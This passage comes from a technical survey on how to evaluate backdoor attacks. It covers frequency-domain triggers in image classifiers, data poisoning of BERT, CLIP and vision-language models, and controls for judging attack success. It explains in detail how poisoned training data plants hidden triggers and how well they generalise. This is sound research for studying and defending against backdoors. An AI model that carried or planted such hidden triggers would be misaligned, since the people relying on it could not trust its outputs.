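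The distinction matters for backdoors because several later papers report that backdoors "lean towards low frequencies" and that networks learn them early. In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the language model BERT to classify film reviews, using data poisoned with a few rare words or a fixed sentence. They separated the model's outputs into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. For triggered reviews, the low-frequency share stayed close to 1 throughout training, and the high-frequency share was typically about a hundredth of the high-frequency share for clean reviews. The low-frequency error also fell much faster for triggered reviews. *SynGhost* (2024) contains a similar result for another attack on language models.

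Wu, Zhang and colleagues state in a footnote that by "frequency" they mean the frequency of the input-output mapping, so their finding is compatible with a trigger at any image frequency. For example, a one-pixel checkerboard has the highest possible image frequency. But if a backdoor makes the network label every image containing the checkerboard "cat", the response frequency among those images is very low because the label doesn't change.

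Part of the finding also follows from how attackers choose labels. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, describe a backdoor as a many-to-one mapping, because every triggered input gets the same output. Among triggered examples alone, all the labels $y_j$ are equal, so the averaging formula above gives the label itself as the smooth part and leaves a remainder of exactly zero. A model that learns the backdoor perfectly therefore has a purely low-frequency response on those examples, whatever the trigger.

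Measuring only among triggered examples also leaves out the change in the network's output between a clean image and its triggered copy, which is very steep for a faint trigger. FTrojan changes a CIFAR-10 image by a norm of about 0.485, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. With a pixel standard deviation of about 0.25, two unrelated images are typically about $\sqrt{2\times0.25^2\times3072}\approx20$ apart. The output therefore has to switch class over about a fortieth of the usual distance between images. From the frequency principle alone, we would expect networks to learn such a steep change late, so the principle doesn't explain why they learn faint image triggers quickly.

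### Training on part of the spectrum

Rao and colleagues ran two experiments to find out where in the image spectrum triggers take effect. They tested two visible triggers, BadNets and IAD, and two invisible ones, WaNet and ISSBA. Both experiments used the same pair of masks on the DCT spectrum. The low mask $m^l$ is 1 where both indices are below a fraction $\xi$ of the image size, and the high mask $m^h$ is 1 where both are above it.

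In the first experiment, they removed everything outside one mask from all the training images, clean and poisoned:

$$x^{l}=D^{-1}\!\left[Z\odot m^{l}\right],\qquad x^{h}=D^{-1}\!\left[Z\odot m^{h}\right]$$

With $\xi=1/3$, they trained networks on the filtered images for 200 epochs and tracked accuracy on clean and triggered images in the training and validation data. The validation images went through the same filter, so this is a fairer test of high frequencies than Wang, Wu and colleagues' test.

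Networks trained on only high frequencies could memorise the clean training images but classified new ones poorly. They quickly learned all the triggers, which also worked on new images. Networks trained on only low frequencies classified new clean images well and learned the visible triggers, but had difficulty learning the WaNet and ISSBA triggers.

In the second experiment, Rao and colleagues left the carrier image whole and filtered only the change made by the trigger. They used the same construction as when they hid a visible patch, except that the mask could select either band, so they could add only the low-frequency or high-frequency part of the change. They varied $\xi$ to transplant larger or smaller parts. For the visible triggers, either part was enough for a working backdoor, and larger parts worked better. For WaNet and ISSBA, the middle and high frequencies were enough but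 the low ones were not.

The results for visible triggers make sense because a patch has energy across almost the whole spectrum. Its brightness affects the low frequencies and its sharp edges affect the high ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, keeping only the high-frequency quadrant of the BadNets change raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.2% to 99.2%.

WaNet's result follows from how a warp changes a picture. Moving a wave sideways by a distance $s$ changes it by up to $2\sin(\pi s/L)$ times its own height, where $L$ is its wavelength. A shift of half a pixel changes a wave 32 pixels long by up to about 10% of its height, and a wave 4 pixels long by up to about 77%. A small warp therefore leaves most of the low-frequency content almost unchanged. Rao and colleagues likewise attribute the invisible triggers' failure at low frequencies to how little those triggers alter the low frequencies.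 The failure is specific to those triggers, since the smooth triggers designed by Zeng and colleagues and others show that networks can learn suitable low-frequency triggers.

Another limitation of both experiments is that they appear to train a new network for every condition. They therefore measure whether a band contains enough information to learn a backdoor from, but not which band a network relies on when trained on the whole trigger. A network trained on the full BadNets patch might use only its edges, or only its brightness, even though a different network could learn the backdoor from either one alone. Training a single network with the full trigger and then testing it with the low-frequency and high-frequency parts separately would show which it uses.

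The pixel range also matters when repeating the first experiment. An image without its low frequencies has an average pixel value of zero, so about half its pixels are negative. Saving it as an ordinary image file would set those pixels to black, which would add new low-frequency content.

### A distribution or a fixed pattern

The two experiments identify bands that contain a usable signal. They can't show that the network memorises a distribution over frequencies, because a network that had learned a fixed pattern would produce the same results. Low-pass filtering the BadNets patch leaves a fixed blurry spot, and high-pass filtering it leaves a fixed set of faint edges. A CNN can learn either as an ordinary spatial pattern.

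Triggers that vary from image to image are more relevant, because no single picture can account for them. The attack by Rao and colleagues uses a different target-class image to build each trigger, but the triggers still share a large component because a rescaling step makes them all positive at almost every frequency.

One can write each trigger as $T_i=\bar T+r_i$, where $\bar T$ is the average over all source images and $r_i$ is what remains. Suppose that the rescaled coefficients average 0.21, as in the worked example given earlier for this attack, and that each one varies between source images with a standard deviation of 0.03. The shared part then has

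$$\frac{0.21^2}{0.21^2+0.03^2}\approx98\%$$

of the trigger's energy. Even if the coefficients varied three times as much, the shared part would still have about 84%.

The artefacts that Rao and colleagues saw in the upper left corner fit this explanation, because the energy of a nearly constant positive spectrum is concentrated there. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* when they spread uniform noise over a DCT spectrum.

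Even when the change to the pixels varies from image to image, the poisoned images can still share a fixed pattern. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) describes an attack that overwrites selected coefficients with fixed values, preferably at frequencies where photographs naturally differ a lot, so that the change to the pixels differs a lot too. Every poisoned image then contains exactly the same wave at each of those frequencies, and a filter matched to that wave would give the same output for all of them.

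The formula used by He and colleagues depends on the images only through the average of each class, which suggests why a shared component is so easy to learn. If an attacker poisons 2,500 CIFAR-10 images from other classes, they make up a third of the target class alongside its 5,000 genuine images, so any fixed trigger appears in the class average at a third of its strength. A trigger whose crests fall in random places would cancel out of the average almost completely. However, CNNs can compute more than averages. A layer can apply a filter, set the negative responses to zero and add up the rest over the whole image, which gives a rough measure of the energy in one band regardless of where the crests are. Spectral memory is therefore possible, but when the poisoned images share a pattern, it is easier for a network to learn that pattern.

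Two results from other attacks support opposite conclusions. The network that Feng and colleagues trained without counterexamples usually also responded to other photographs' amplitudes, as spectral memory predicts.

ISSBA, however, is a problem for the strongest form of the thesis. When its designers swapped the noise patterns between images, the attack mostly failed on ImageNet, though not on faces. The swap didn't change the patterns or their distribution over frequencies, so the ImageNet network must have learned something about how each pattern relates to the image it was made for.

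### Controls that would separate the explanations

The following controls all use one trained network. They alter $\Delta$, the triggered image minus the clean one, and leave the carrier unchanged. Each altered trigger should have the same energy as the original, and the evaluator should also test it on a clean network, in case it pushes images into the target class without a backdoor.

**Scramble the phase.** This is the most direct test of the thesis, because it keeps the strength of every wave and destroys the pattern:

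1. Take the Fourier transform of $\Delta$ and keep its amplitudes.
2. Take the Fourier transform of an image of random noise and keep its phases. Because the noise image is real, its phases have the symmetry needed to produce a real image again.
3. Combine the two, but leave the original zero-frequency coefficient in place so that average brightness doesn't change.
4. Invert the transform and add the result to the carrier.
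5. Repeat with different noise for each image and measure ASR.

A white 3×3 BadNets patch on a mid-grey 32×32 image changes nine pixels by about 127 levels. Scrambling the patch's phases spreads the same energy over the whole image as noise of about 12 levels per pixel and leaves the amplitude spectrum unchanged. If the network has memorised only amplitudes, as the thesis holds, this noise should trigger the backdoor as reliably as the patch does, which seems very unlikely.

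Even if the ASR is high, the network may be treating any unusual fine detail as the trigger, so the evaluator should also test noise of equal energy in a different band. If that noise also activates the backdoor, the network hasn't memorised a particular distribution.

Another test is to move or mirror the pattern $\Delta$ and measure ASR again. Sliding $\Delta$ sideways with wraparound leaves its Fourier amplitudes unchanged. Mirroring it only reverses the signs of some DCT coefficients, which is why Li, Liu and colleagues could show that the same patch in different corners has the same DCT apart from signs. If ASR falls, position matters and the amplitudes alone aren't enough to trigger the backdoor. If ASR doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous, because a CNN applies its filters everywhere and can recognise a fixed local pattern in a new place. Mirroring is only informative if the training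 pipeline didn't mirror images at random.

When triggers vary, the network may still have learned only their shared mean. To check this, one can average $\Delta$ over several hundred carriers to get $\bar\Delta$, and then test the network with $\bar\Delta$ alone and with $\Delta-\bar\Delta$ scaled back up to the original energy. The scaling factor is about 7 in the 98% example above. If the mean works alone and the remainder doesn't, the apparent variety of the triggers played no part. Training a new network on the remainder only would show whether the varying part can support a backdoor by itself.

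The ISSBA test swaps the changes between carrier images, so the set of changes stays the same and only their link to particular images is broken.

| What the network responds to | Phase scrambled | Pattern moved | Shared mean removed | Changes exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed pattern in one place | ASR falls | Falls | Falls | Holds |
| A local pattern in any place | Falls | Holds | Falls if the pattern is always in the same place | Holds |
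| Energy in certain bands | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| A relation between trigger and carrier | Falls | Falls | Mostly holds | Falls |

Real networks may combine these, so intermediate values are likely. A network might also group triggers by something that none of these controls isolates. *Lilith* (2026), for example, looks for the common factor in the network's internal representation.

### Controls in speech and vision-language models

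The fullest set of comparable tests comes from speaker identification. In *GDBack*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a filter that delays sound near one frequency without changing the strength of any frequency. With their settings, sound at 4,000 Hz arrives about 190 samples (12 milliseconds) late. They trained a network on speech poisoned this way, then altered the trigger without changing the network.

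Keeping only the phase change gave an ASR of 99.8%. Keeping only the magnitude change gave 0.3%, and undoing the filter gave 0.1%, compared with 0.2% for clean speech. The filter is designed to leave magnitudes almost unchanged, so both of the latter conditions nearly restore the original recording, which makes these results less informative than they look. They do show that the real trigger isn't an accidental by-product of the processing. The backdoor also clearly doesn't depend on the overall amplitude spectrum, which is practically the same in triggered and clean recordings.

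In other tests by Xiong and colleagues, shifting the whole recording by 80 milliseconds left ASR at 99.8%, so the network hadn't learned a pattern at a fixed time. Moving the delay from 4,000 Hz to 3,500 or 4,500 Hz cut ASR from 98.7% to 0.9% and 1.5%, so it had learned something quite specific about frequency. But when they trained a new network for each setting, the attack worked over a broad range of frequencies. Retraining tests what a network can learn rather than what a particular network has learned, as do the masking experiments of Rao and colleagues.

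In *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) tested image triggers on vision-language models, which produce text about a picture. They mixed another image's amplitudes into the carrier and kept the carrier's phase, much as Feng and colleagues did. They then limited the trigger to one frequency band at a time without retraining. In three models, the low band alone gave an ASR of 50% to 56%, while the middle and high bands gave 0% to 4%.

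Prodhan and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is mainly sensitive to low frequencies, but the triggers they compared differed greatly in energy. The low-band trigger had a PSNR of 29.2 dB, compared with 45.6 dB for the middle band and 47.7 dB for the high band, so its squared change to the image was about 43 times that of the middle-band trigger and 70 times that of the high-band trigger. In a separate test, they weakened the usual trigger until its PSNR was about 33 dB, and ASR fell to between 20% and 32%. A trigger at 45 dB would probably have failed in any band. Repeating the band comparison with equal energy in each band, or with energy in proportion to how much photographs naturally vary there, would show whether these models are more sensitive to low frequencies.

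## Testing the backdoor on unfamiliar images

The controls described so far change the trigger but not the carrier images. To find out how much a backdoor depends on its carrier images, an evaluator keeps the network and trigger as they were in training and tests them on images less and less like the training data.

A high attack success rate (ASR) on strange images is easy to misread. For each set of carriers, the evaluator should therefore measure how often each of two networks chooses the target class, with and without the trigger:

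- **Clean network, no trigger.** A high rate means that the images resemble the target class anyway.
- **Clean network, trigger.** If the trigger raises the rate, it misleads networks that have no backdoor.
- **Backdoored network, no trigger.** A high rate here but not in the clean network means that poisoning has made the target class the usual answer to such images.
- **Backdoored network, trigger.** This is the ASR, which means little without the other three.

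The clean network should have the same architecture and training settings as the backdoored one. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) included such reference networks in its experiments on physical triggers.

### From held-out images to noise

| Carriers | What a high ASR shows, if the other rates are low | Further control |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | The trigger works on new images of familiar kinds | Leave out the target class |
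| Classes absent from the poisoned set | The backdoor isn't tied to the classes that carried the trigger in training | ASR on classes that did carry it |
| Another dataset | The backdoor doesn't need the training set's style or subjects | Same image size and file format; no pictures of the target class |
| New photographs | The trigger works on pictures from a new camera | The same scenes without the trigger |
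| Blank images | The trigger is enough by itself | Many different colours and brightness levels |
| Random noise | The trigger works amid strong interference | The same noise images without the trigger |

In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only target-class images and then measures ASR on the other classes, so the trigger is always tested on classes that had no poisoned images. Yang and colleagues got an ASR above 83% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet after adding their checkerboard to 0.4% of the training images, all from the target class. The training data still included correctly labelled images of the other classes, so the network had been trained to recognise them.

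A stricter test uses classes that were absent from the training data. *BadCLIP* (2023) describes an attack on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The attacker adapts the model using some of a dataset's classes and tests it on the rest, and ASR on those averaged 99.0%. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) later reproduced the attack on ten datasets. ASR was 99.0% on the classes used for adaptation and 96.7% on the others, while accuracy without the trigger fell from 81.7% to 68.9%. The backdoor therefore generalised to new classes better than the model's accuracy did. But BadCLIP's trigger is learned rather than fixed in advance, so it might also mislead a clean CLIP model.

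A thousand copies of the same blank grey image amount to one test, so ASR can only be 0% or 100%. Blank images also don't suit FIBA, which keeps the carrier's phase, because a uniform image has no waves above zero frequency and so no meaningful phases. Software sets these phases to zero or fills them with rounding errors. If they are zero, all the borrowed waves peak in the top left corner and add up to a bright spot unlike anything in the poisoned training images.

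Random noise can hide a weak trigger. Uniformly random pixels have a standard deviation of about 74 brightness levels, and FTrojan's total squared change to a 32×32 colour image is about 11,200. The detectability measure used earlier is then $d^2=11{,}200/74^2\approx2$, or $d\approx1.4$. At that value, even the best linear detector would misjudge about a quarter of the images. An ASR near 100% on noise images this small would be suspicious, since the network could hardly be detecting the trigger. On a 224×224 image, with 49 blocks and a strength of 50, $d$ is about 17 and the trigger is easy to detect.

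### When the target class is the default

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' outputs across eight datasets tended to drift towards one constant answer as inputs became less familiar. For an ordinary classifier, this answer is close to the share of each class among the training labels. They argue that unfamiliar images produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants built into those layers increasingly determine the output. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

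None of this work involved backdoors, but it suggests a problem for testing them, because poisoning with false labels makes the target class more common. In the ISSBA experiment on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used 200 classes of equal size and poisoned 10% of the images. The target class then had about 10.5% of the labels and every other class about 0.45%. A network that relied on these label frequencies when given pure noise would predict the target class, with or without a trigger. This may not happen in practice, because nearly all the extra target labels were on images with a trigger, so the evaluator has to measure how often the network assigns noise without a trigger to the target class.

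The figures in the next table are hypothetical. They show the percentage of images assigned to the target class, with 1,000 carriers in each row.

| Carriers | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 99.2 |
| Photographs from another dataset | 8.4 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 96.8 |
| Random noise | 2.0 | 1.7 | 97.5 | 98.3 |

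The trigger changes far fewer classifications on noise than on photographs, even though its attack success rate (ASR) is slightly higher on noise. The backdoored network puts 975 of the 1,000 noise images in the target class without a trigger, and adding the trigger raises that to 983. On photographs, the trigger raises the number from 116 to 968. If no image leaves the target class when triggered, the trigger converts 96% of the photographs that started outside that class, but only 32% of the noise images that did (8 of 25).

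If a backdoored network already puts noise images in the target class without the trigger, controls on a clean network won't show this, because the clean network has a different default class. An evaluator who ran only those controls would wrongly conclude that the trigger works on noise. The safest score is the share of images that switch to the target class when the trigger is added, counting only images that the backdoored network puts in another class without it.

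### ISSBA on foreign images

ISSBA achieved ASRs of nearly 100% on COCO photographs and random pixels, with both the ImageNet network and the face network. However, Li and colleagues did not report an important control, which is how often the backdoored networks chose the target class for the same images without the trigger. A default class is a less likely explanation for the ImageNet network's ASR on COCO, because that network had learned from similar pictures. But the face network had never seen most of the objects in COCO, and neither network had seen anything like random pixels, so a default class could explain much of the ASR in those three cases.

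In this test, ISSBA's encoder made a new noise pattern for each unfamiliar image, so every pattern still matched its image. That match can matter a great deal. In the separate exchange test, which used ordinary test images, patterns made for other images had an ASR of only 23.3% on ImageNet, though 98.1% on faces. Since the trigger never worked on a clean ImageNet network, even the mismatched patterns must have kept some effect.

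Nguyen and Tran similarly swapped triggers between images to test their input-aware attack, IAD. When images carried a trigger made for another image, the network still labelled between 88.2% (CIFAR-10) and 96.8% (German traffic signs) of them correctly. On CIFAR-10, therefore, it can have assigned at most about 12% to the target class.

Swapping the added patterns between images changes almost nothing for FTrojan, because it adds the same pattern to every image. The swap would be more informative for FIBA, where the added waves take their phase from each image, but no one seems to have tested this.

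ISSBA's results carry over only partly to fixed spectral triggers. A fixed trigger doesn't have to be adapted to each image, which should help it work on unfamiliar ones. But FTrojan's trigger is much fainter than ISSBA's, and unfamiliar texture can hide a fainter trigger more easily. On ImageNet, ISSBA had a PSNR of 27.2 dB and FTrojan 37.7 dB, so ISSBA's squared change to the image was about 11 times as large.

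### New photographs

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested two CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets backdoors on camera photographs. The trigger was a small black-and-white square. The first network had learned it in a fixed position, and the second had trained on poisoned images that the researchers randomly flipped, shrank and padded. Some photographs showed printed CIFAR-10 images, and others showed pictures quite unlike the training data. The first network gave all the photographs their ordinary labels, while the second classified them all as "deer", the target class.

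Li, Zhai and colleagues suggest that the second network had linked the trigger to the label so strongly that it somewhat ignored the rest of the image. That is plausible, but they show only a few photographs and give no ASR for them. The first network is a useful control because it shows that not every CIFAR-10 network classifies these pictures as deer. However, the second network may have labelled unfamiliar images "deer" by default, since a quarter of its training set was poisoned and about a third of all its labels were "deer". Testing it on the same scenes without the square would help to check this.

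The explanation applies less directly to spectral triggers. A BadNets patch replaces the pixels it covers, so a network can detect it from those pixels alone. FTrojan's pattern shares every pixel with the carrier image, so the network has to filter out the carrier's content to detect it. This is easy when the carrier is smooth but harder when it has detail at the trigger's frequencies.

### Fixed frequency patterns on other datasets

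The most direct test of FTrojan comes from face-forgery detection, where a network decides whether a face is real or fake. In *Poisoned Forgery Face*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on the FaceForensics++ (FF++) videos and tested them, without retraining, on two other face-video datasets, Celeb-DF and DeepFakeDetection (DFD). They put triggers in real faces from 10% of the training videos and did not change the labels. They also tested SIG, which adds a fixed sine wave. In the version *InverTune* (2025) describes, the wave has six cycles across the image and appears as vertical stripes.

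BD-AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake with the trigger as more real than a random fake without it. A trigger with no effect scores 50%. Both groups of fakes come from the same dataset, so a detector's general tendency to rate images as real doesn't raise the score.

| Detector | Trigger | FF++ (%) | Celeb-DF (%) | DFD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | FTrojan | 94.5 | 96.3 | 92.8 |
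| Xception | SIG | 99.6 | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| SBI | FTrojan | 65.5 | 87.4 | 59.5 |
| SBI | SIG | 61.2 | 71.7 | 57.8 |
| Face X-ray | FTrojan | 47.3 | 54.8 | 56.0 |
| Face X-ray | SIG | 60.3 | 90.2 | 75.8 |

In Xception, a CNN trained on real and fake faces, both triggers worked about as well on videos from Celeb-DF and DFD as on FF++. This is good evidence that a fixed frequency pattern can carry over to a new dataset, although all three datasets contain faces. The other two detectors make their own fakes by blending real training images, so the trigger ends up in both classes. FTrojan barely planted a backdoor in Face X-ray, so its low scores with that detector on Celeb-DF and DFD don't show that the trigger fails to generalise.

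BD-AUC compares rankings, so a BD-AUC of 95% doesn't mean that the detector accepts 95% of triggered fakes as real. The study gives no BD-AUC for clean detectors, so part of the effect could come from added texture that makes any fake look more real.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) also tested SIG on more varied pictures in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They trained CLIP models on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. On ImageNet pictures, the stripes produced the target label, "banana", 67.3% of the time with a ResNet-50 image encoder and 82.9% with a vision transformer. When they removed the most unusual 10% of the training images and retrained the ResNet-50 model, ASR fell below 1% for nearly every trigger they tried, so the stripes probably don't produce "banana" without the poisoning. However, they didn't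 measure ASR on held-out CC3M images, so the effect of changing datasets is unknown.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on the face-forgery study, report a less favourable result in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*. They used an image generator to restyle the training pictures of a captioning model, poisoned 5% of them and tested the model on ordinary COCO photographs. A low-frequency trigger had an ASR of 51.5% after training on expressionist images and 1.0% after training on "realism" images. Blend stayed above 98% both times. The BadNets patch fell to 7.7% and 14.3%, but it worked well again when at least a tenth of the training images had their original style. The researchers suggest that the model had failed to separate the patch from the style of the pictures around it. The same could be true of the low-frequency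 trigger, and a few ordinary images in the training set might be enough to prevent it.

Feng and colleagues don't seem to have run a comparable test on FIBA. They changed the image that supplied the trigger's amplitudes, but they didn't test a trained network on carrier images from another dataset.

### Accidental activation

A backdoor might also respond to an unaltered image. No published study appears to measure how often natural texture, sensor noise or compression artefacts activate FTrojan or FIBA. Benign accuracy indirectly limits how often this could happen, since frequent false activations would lower it. FTrojan lowered benign accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10. But those test images came from the same source as the training images, and images from a new camera or of an unusual fabric could activate the backdoor at a different rate.

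Yang and colleagues chose a checkerboard trigger because natural images vary little along that pattern. An ordinary photograph should therefore rarely contain much of it, which gives some reason to expect few false alarms. Photographs of woven cloth, wire mesh and screens are obvious exceptions to test.

Whether sensor noise could activate the backdoor depends on what the network has learned. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 levels in a colour channel gives each orthonormal DCT coefficient a standard deviation of 3. FTrojan changes its chosen coefficients by 30, or ten standard deviations, so this noise is very unlikely to imitate the change in even one of them. But noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 levels in U and V has the same total energy as the trigger. If the network responds to any extra fine detail in colour, rather than to the particular pattern, many slightly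 noisy photographs could activate the backdoor.

Networks can learn compression artefacts, since *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* describes earlier attacks that used them as triggers. An evaluator can accidentally create such a backdoor by saving the poisoned images as JPEGs and leaving the rest uncompressed. Ordinary JPEGs might then activate it.

Backdoors can arise without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake in CC3M, all with the same caption. They used optimisation to recover triggers from two CLIP models, and the triggers looked like the cake. When added to ImageNet pictures, they had success rates of 92.4% and 98.9%. Optimised patterns can also fool models with no backdoor, so a model trained without the cake pictures would be a useful control.

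One can measure accidental activation by running untriggered images from new sources through the clean and backdoored networks and counting those that only the backdoored network assigns to the target class. Two clean networks also disagree on some images, so repeating the count with a second clean network in place of the backdoored one gives a baseline. If the count for the backdoored network is zero among 3,000 independent images, the true rate for images from those sources is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

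## Testing the backdoor with altered triggers

The trigger, like the carrier images, can differ between training and use. For example, an attacker may apply a stronger version of it, or a camera may shift the trigger's position. To measure the effect of such a trigger shift, an evaluator keeps the trained network and the carrier images fixed and changes the trigger.

### Moved, mirrored and recoloured patches

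Li, Zhai and colleagues, whose camera photographs appeared in the previous section, also altered a BadNets trigger in digital images. They trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner of the poisoned images. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, ASR fell from 100% to below 50%. They also varied the grey value, originally 128, between 0 and 255. Darker values made ASR fall sharply, and brighter ones had no effect.

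A shift of two or three pixels is under a tenth of the image's width, but it is large relative to the trigger. A 3×3 square that moves sideways by one pixel still covers six of its original nine pixels. After two pixels it covers three, and after three it covers none. A network that recognised the square anywhere would still respond, so these networks had learned the position as well as the pattern. The corner may have been part of the cue, since most CNNs surround an image with zeros before filtering it.

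In another test, they mirrored whole images from left to right, which put a black-and-white version of the square in the bottom left corner. ASR fell from 100% to 1.1% in VGG-19 and 0.8% in ResNet-34, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. A clean-label attack with a symmetrical trigger kept its ASR of about 96% in VGG-19, so mirroring the images doesn't explain why the square failed.

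Li, Zhai and colleagues then trained new networks after randomly mirroring, shrinking and padding each poisoned image. The square now had an ASR of 100% in every test. In one of these, which shrank images by four pixels, the ordinary backdoor's ASR had been only 1.6% in VGG-19. When the square always appears in the same corner, its position predicts the target class as well as its pattern does, so training doesn't discourage the network from using both. The random changes vary the position, leaving the pattern as the only thing the poisoned images share.

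However, the test changes came from the same set as the training changes, so this result doesn't show that the network generalised to triggers outside the range it had trained on. The wider range also made the clean-label attack, which poisons fewer images, less effective with an unaltered trigger. In VGG-19, its ASR fell from 95.6% to 86.0%.

For anyone repeating these tests, it matters whether the training images are cropped before or after the trigger is added. Li, Zhai and colleagues randomly cropped the images before adding the square, so its position never varied. Ordinary training code usually applies random cropping after loading the data, when a data-only attacker has already added the trigger. The network then trains on shifted copies of the trigger, and the backdoor is probably less sensitive to position.

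A one-pixel shift would be a severe test for FTrojan. Shifting the trigger sideways by one pixel nearly inverts its (31,31) checkerboard and moves its (15,15) pattern by about a quarter of a cycle. The correlations between the original and shifted versions are about $\cos(31\pi/32)=-0.995$ for the first and $\cos(15\pi/32)=0.098$ for the second. The two parts have equal energy, so the correlation for the whole trigger is the average of these values, about −0.45. A filter matched to the original trigger would respond negatively to the shifted one, even though the two have nearly the same amplitudes.

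### Weaker and stronger triggers

In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of changing only the trigger's strength. They used seven attacks with 13 kinds of trigger, and varied the opacity or size of a patch, the opacity of a blended picture, the amplitude of a sine wave, the amount of warping or compression, and the strength of a colour filter. For each kind of trigger, they trained a separate network at each strength and tested every network at all of them.

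The table shows some of their results for a square BadNets patch, with ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and 5% of the data poisoned. Each column of results gives the ASRs for one trained network, in per cent.

| Test opacity | Trained at 0.3 | Trained at 0.6 | Trained at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.2 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 89.0 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 10.3 |
| 0.4 | 99.8 | 91.3 | 15.7 |
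| 0.5 | 100 | 99.1 | 46.5 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 99.9 | 84.4 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 97.0 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column provides a worked example of the trigger generalisation gap. The ASR with the training trigger, at an opacity of 1.0, is 100%, and the average over the nine unseen opacities is 52.6%:

$$\text{gap}=\max(0,\ 100-52.6)=47.4\text{ points}$$

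Testing the same network only at opacities from 0.6 to 0.9 would give an average ASR of 95.2% and a gap of 4.8 points. For the network trained at 0.3, testing only stronger patches gives an average above the 98.7% ASR for the training trigger, so the gap is zero. A gap therefore can't be interpreted without a list of the test triggers, and it should be reported with the lowest ASR on that list.

The lowest values in the table are close to 10%, which suggests that Lin and colleagues counted images already in the target class. Leaving these out would lower an ASR of 10% to about zero and increase the 47.4-point gap to about 53 points.

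A network trained on a faint patch also responds to a solid one, but a network trained on a solid patch does not respond to a faint one. Lin and colleagues call the first result generalisation and the second overfitting. To explain both results, they identified the neurons most involved in the backdoor and found that these became more active as the test trigger grew stronger.

A simple threshold would produce much the same pattern. Suppose the network's evidence for the patch is proportional to opacity, and training places the threshold halfway between clean and poisoned images. A patch at half the training opacity would then be at the threshold, so about half the images should cross it. For training opacities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the ASRs at half opacity were 64.8%, 43.4%, 53.8% and 46.5%, which fits quite well.

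The study didn't test FTrojan or FIBA. The closest trigger to FTrojan's was SIG, whose sine wave makes the same change to the Fourier coefficients of every image. A CIFAR-10 network trained with an amplitude of 10 had an ASR of 96.5% at an amplitude of 20, while one trained at 20 had an ASR of 19.8% at 10. For training amplitudes of 14 or more, ASR passed 50% at about two thirds of the training amplitude, a higher threshold than for the patch. If FTrojan behaves like SIG or the patch, a backdoor trained at a strength of 30 should start to fail between 15 and 20. Testing it at 10, 15, 20, 30 and 45 would locate the threshold, provided the evaluator keeps the images in floating point so that rounding doesn't remove the weaker triggers.

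Changing a patch's size has less regular effects. On CelebA faces, a network trained on a flower patch 8 pixels wide had an ASR of 99.5% with a flower 10 pixels wide but only 37.2% with one 12 pixels wide, against a floor of about 28%. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to the small overlap between patches of different sizes. Changing a patch's opacity multiplies every spectral coefficient by the same factor, but enlarging the patch also moves energy to lower frequencies, so a "stronger" trigger can mean two quite different shifts.

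The lopsided pattern also appeared in seven other architectures, but its extent varied. With 10% of the training data poisoned using a solid patch, ResNet-18 had an ASR of 11.0% when the test patch had an opacity of 0.2, while SimpleViT, a vision transformer, had 70.2%.

### Mixing strengths in training

Lin and colleagues also trained networks on two patch opacities at once. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, using a patch opacity of 0.1 for half of the poisoned images and a higher opacity for the other half. They then measured each network's worst ASR over test opacities from 0.1 to 1.0.

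In their abstract, Lin and colleagues give their main result as a rise from 10.61% to 92.77% from mixing opacities of 1.0 and 0.1. However, their detailed results give 92.77% for a mixture of 0.7 and 0.1, and 66.98% for 1.0 and 0.1. All seven mixtures they compared did far better than 10.61%, so the conclusion still holds, but anyone trying to reproduce 92.77% with the opacities in the abstract would probably fail.

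Even the correct figure doesn't measure generalisation to an unseen strength, because the worst case is always a test opacity of 0.1, which the mixed networks had trained on. Training on the strong patch also seems to help the network learn the faint one. When the patch had an opacity of 0.1 in all the poisoned images, ASR at that opacity was 11.6%, which is close to the floor. When half of those images had the patch at 0.7 instead, ASR at 0.1 was 92.8%. The network may first learn the pattern from the clearer examples and then find it in the fainter ones.

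The 10.61% baseline also makes single-strength training look worse than it is, because the comparison it comes from leaves out training opacities below 0.4. A network trained only at 0.3 had an ASR of 92.6% at a test opacity of 0.2 and over 99% at 0.3 and above. It failed badly only at 0.1, so mixing helped mainly at that opacity.

DUBA also combines weak training triggers with strong test triggers, which have larger mixing weights and fewer masked pixels. Gao and colleagues compared their usual weights of 0.4 and 0.6 with other choices:

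| Training weight | Test weight | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
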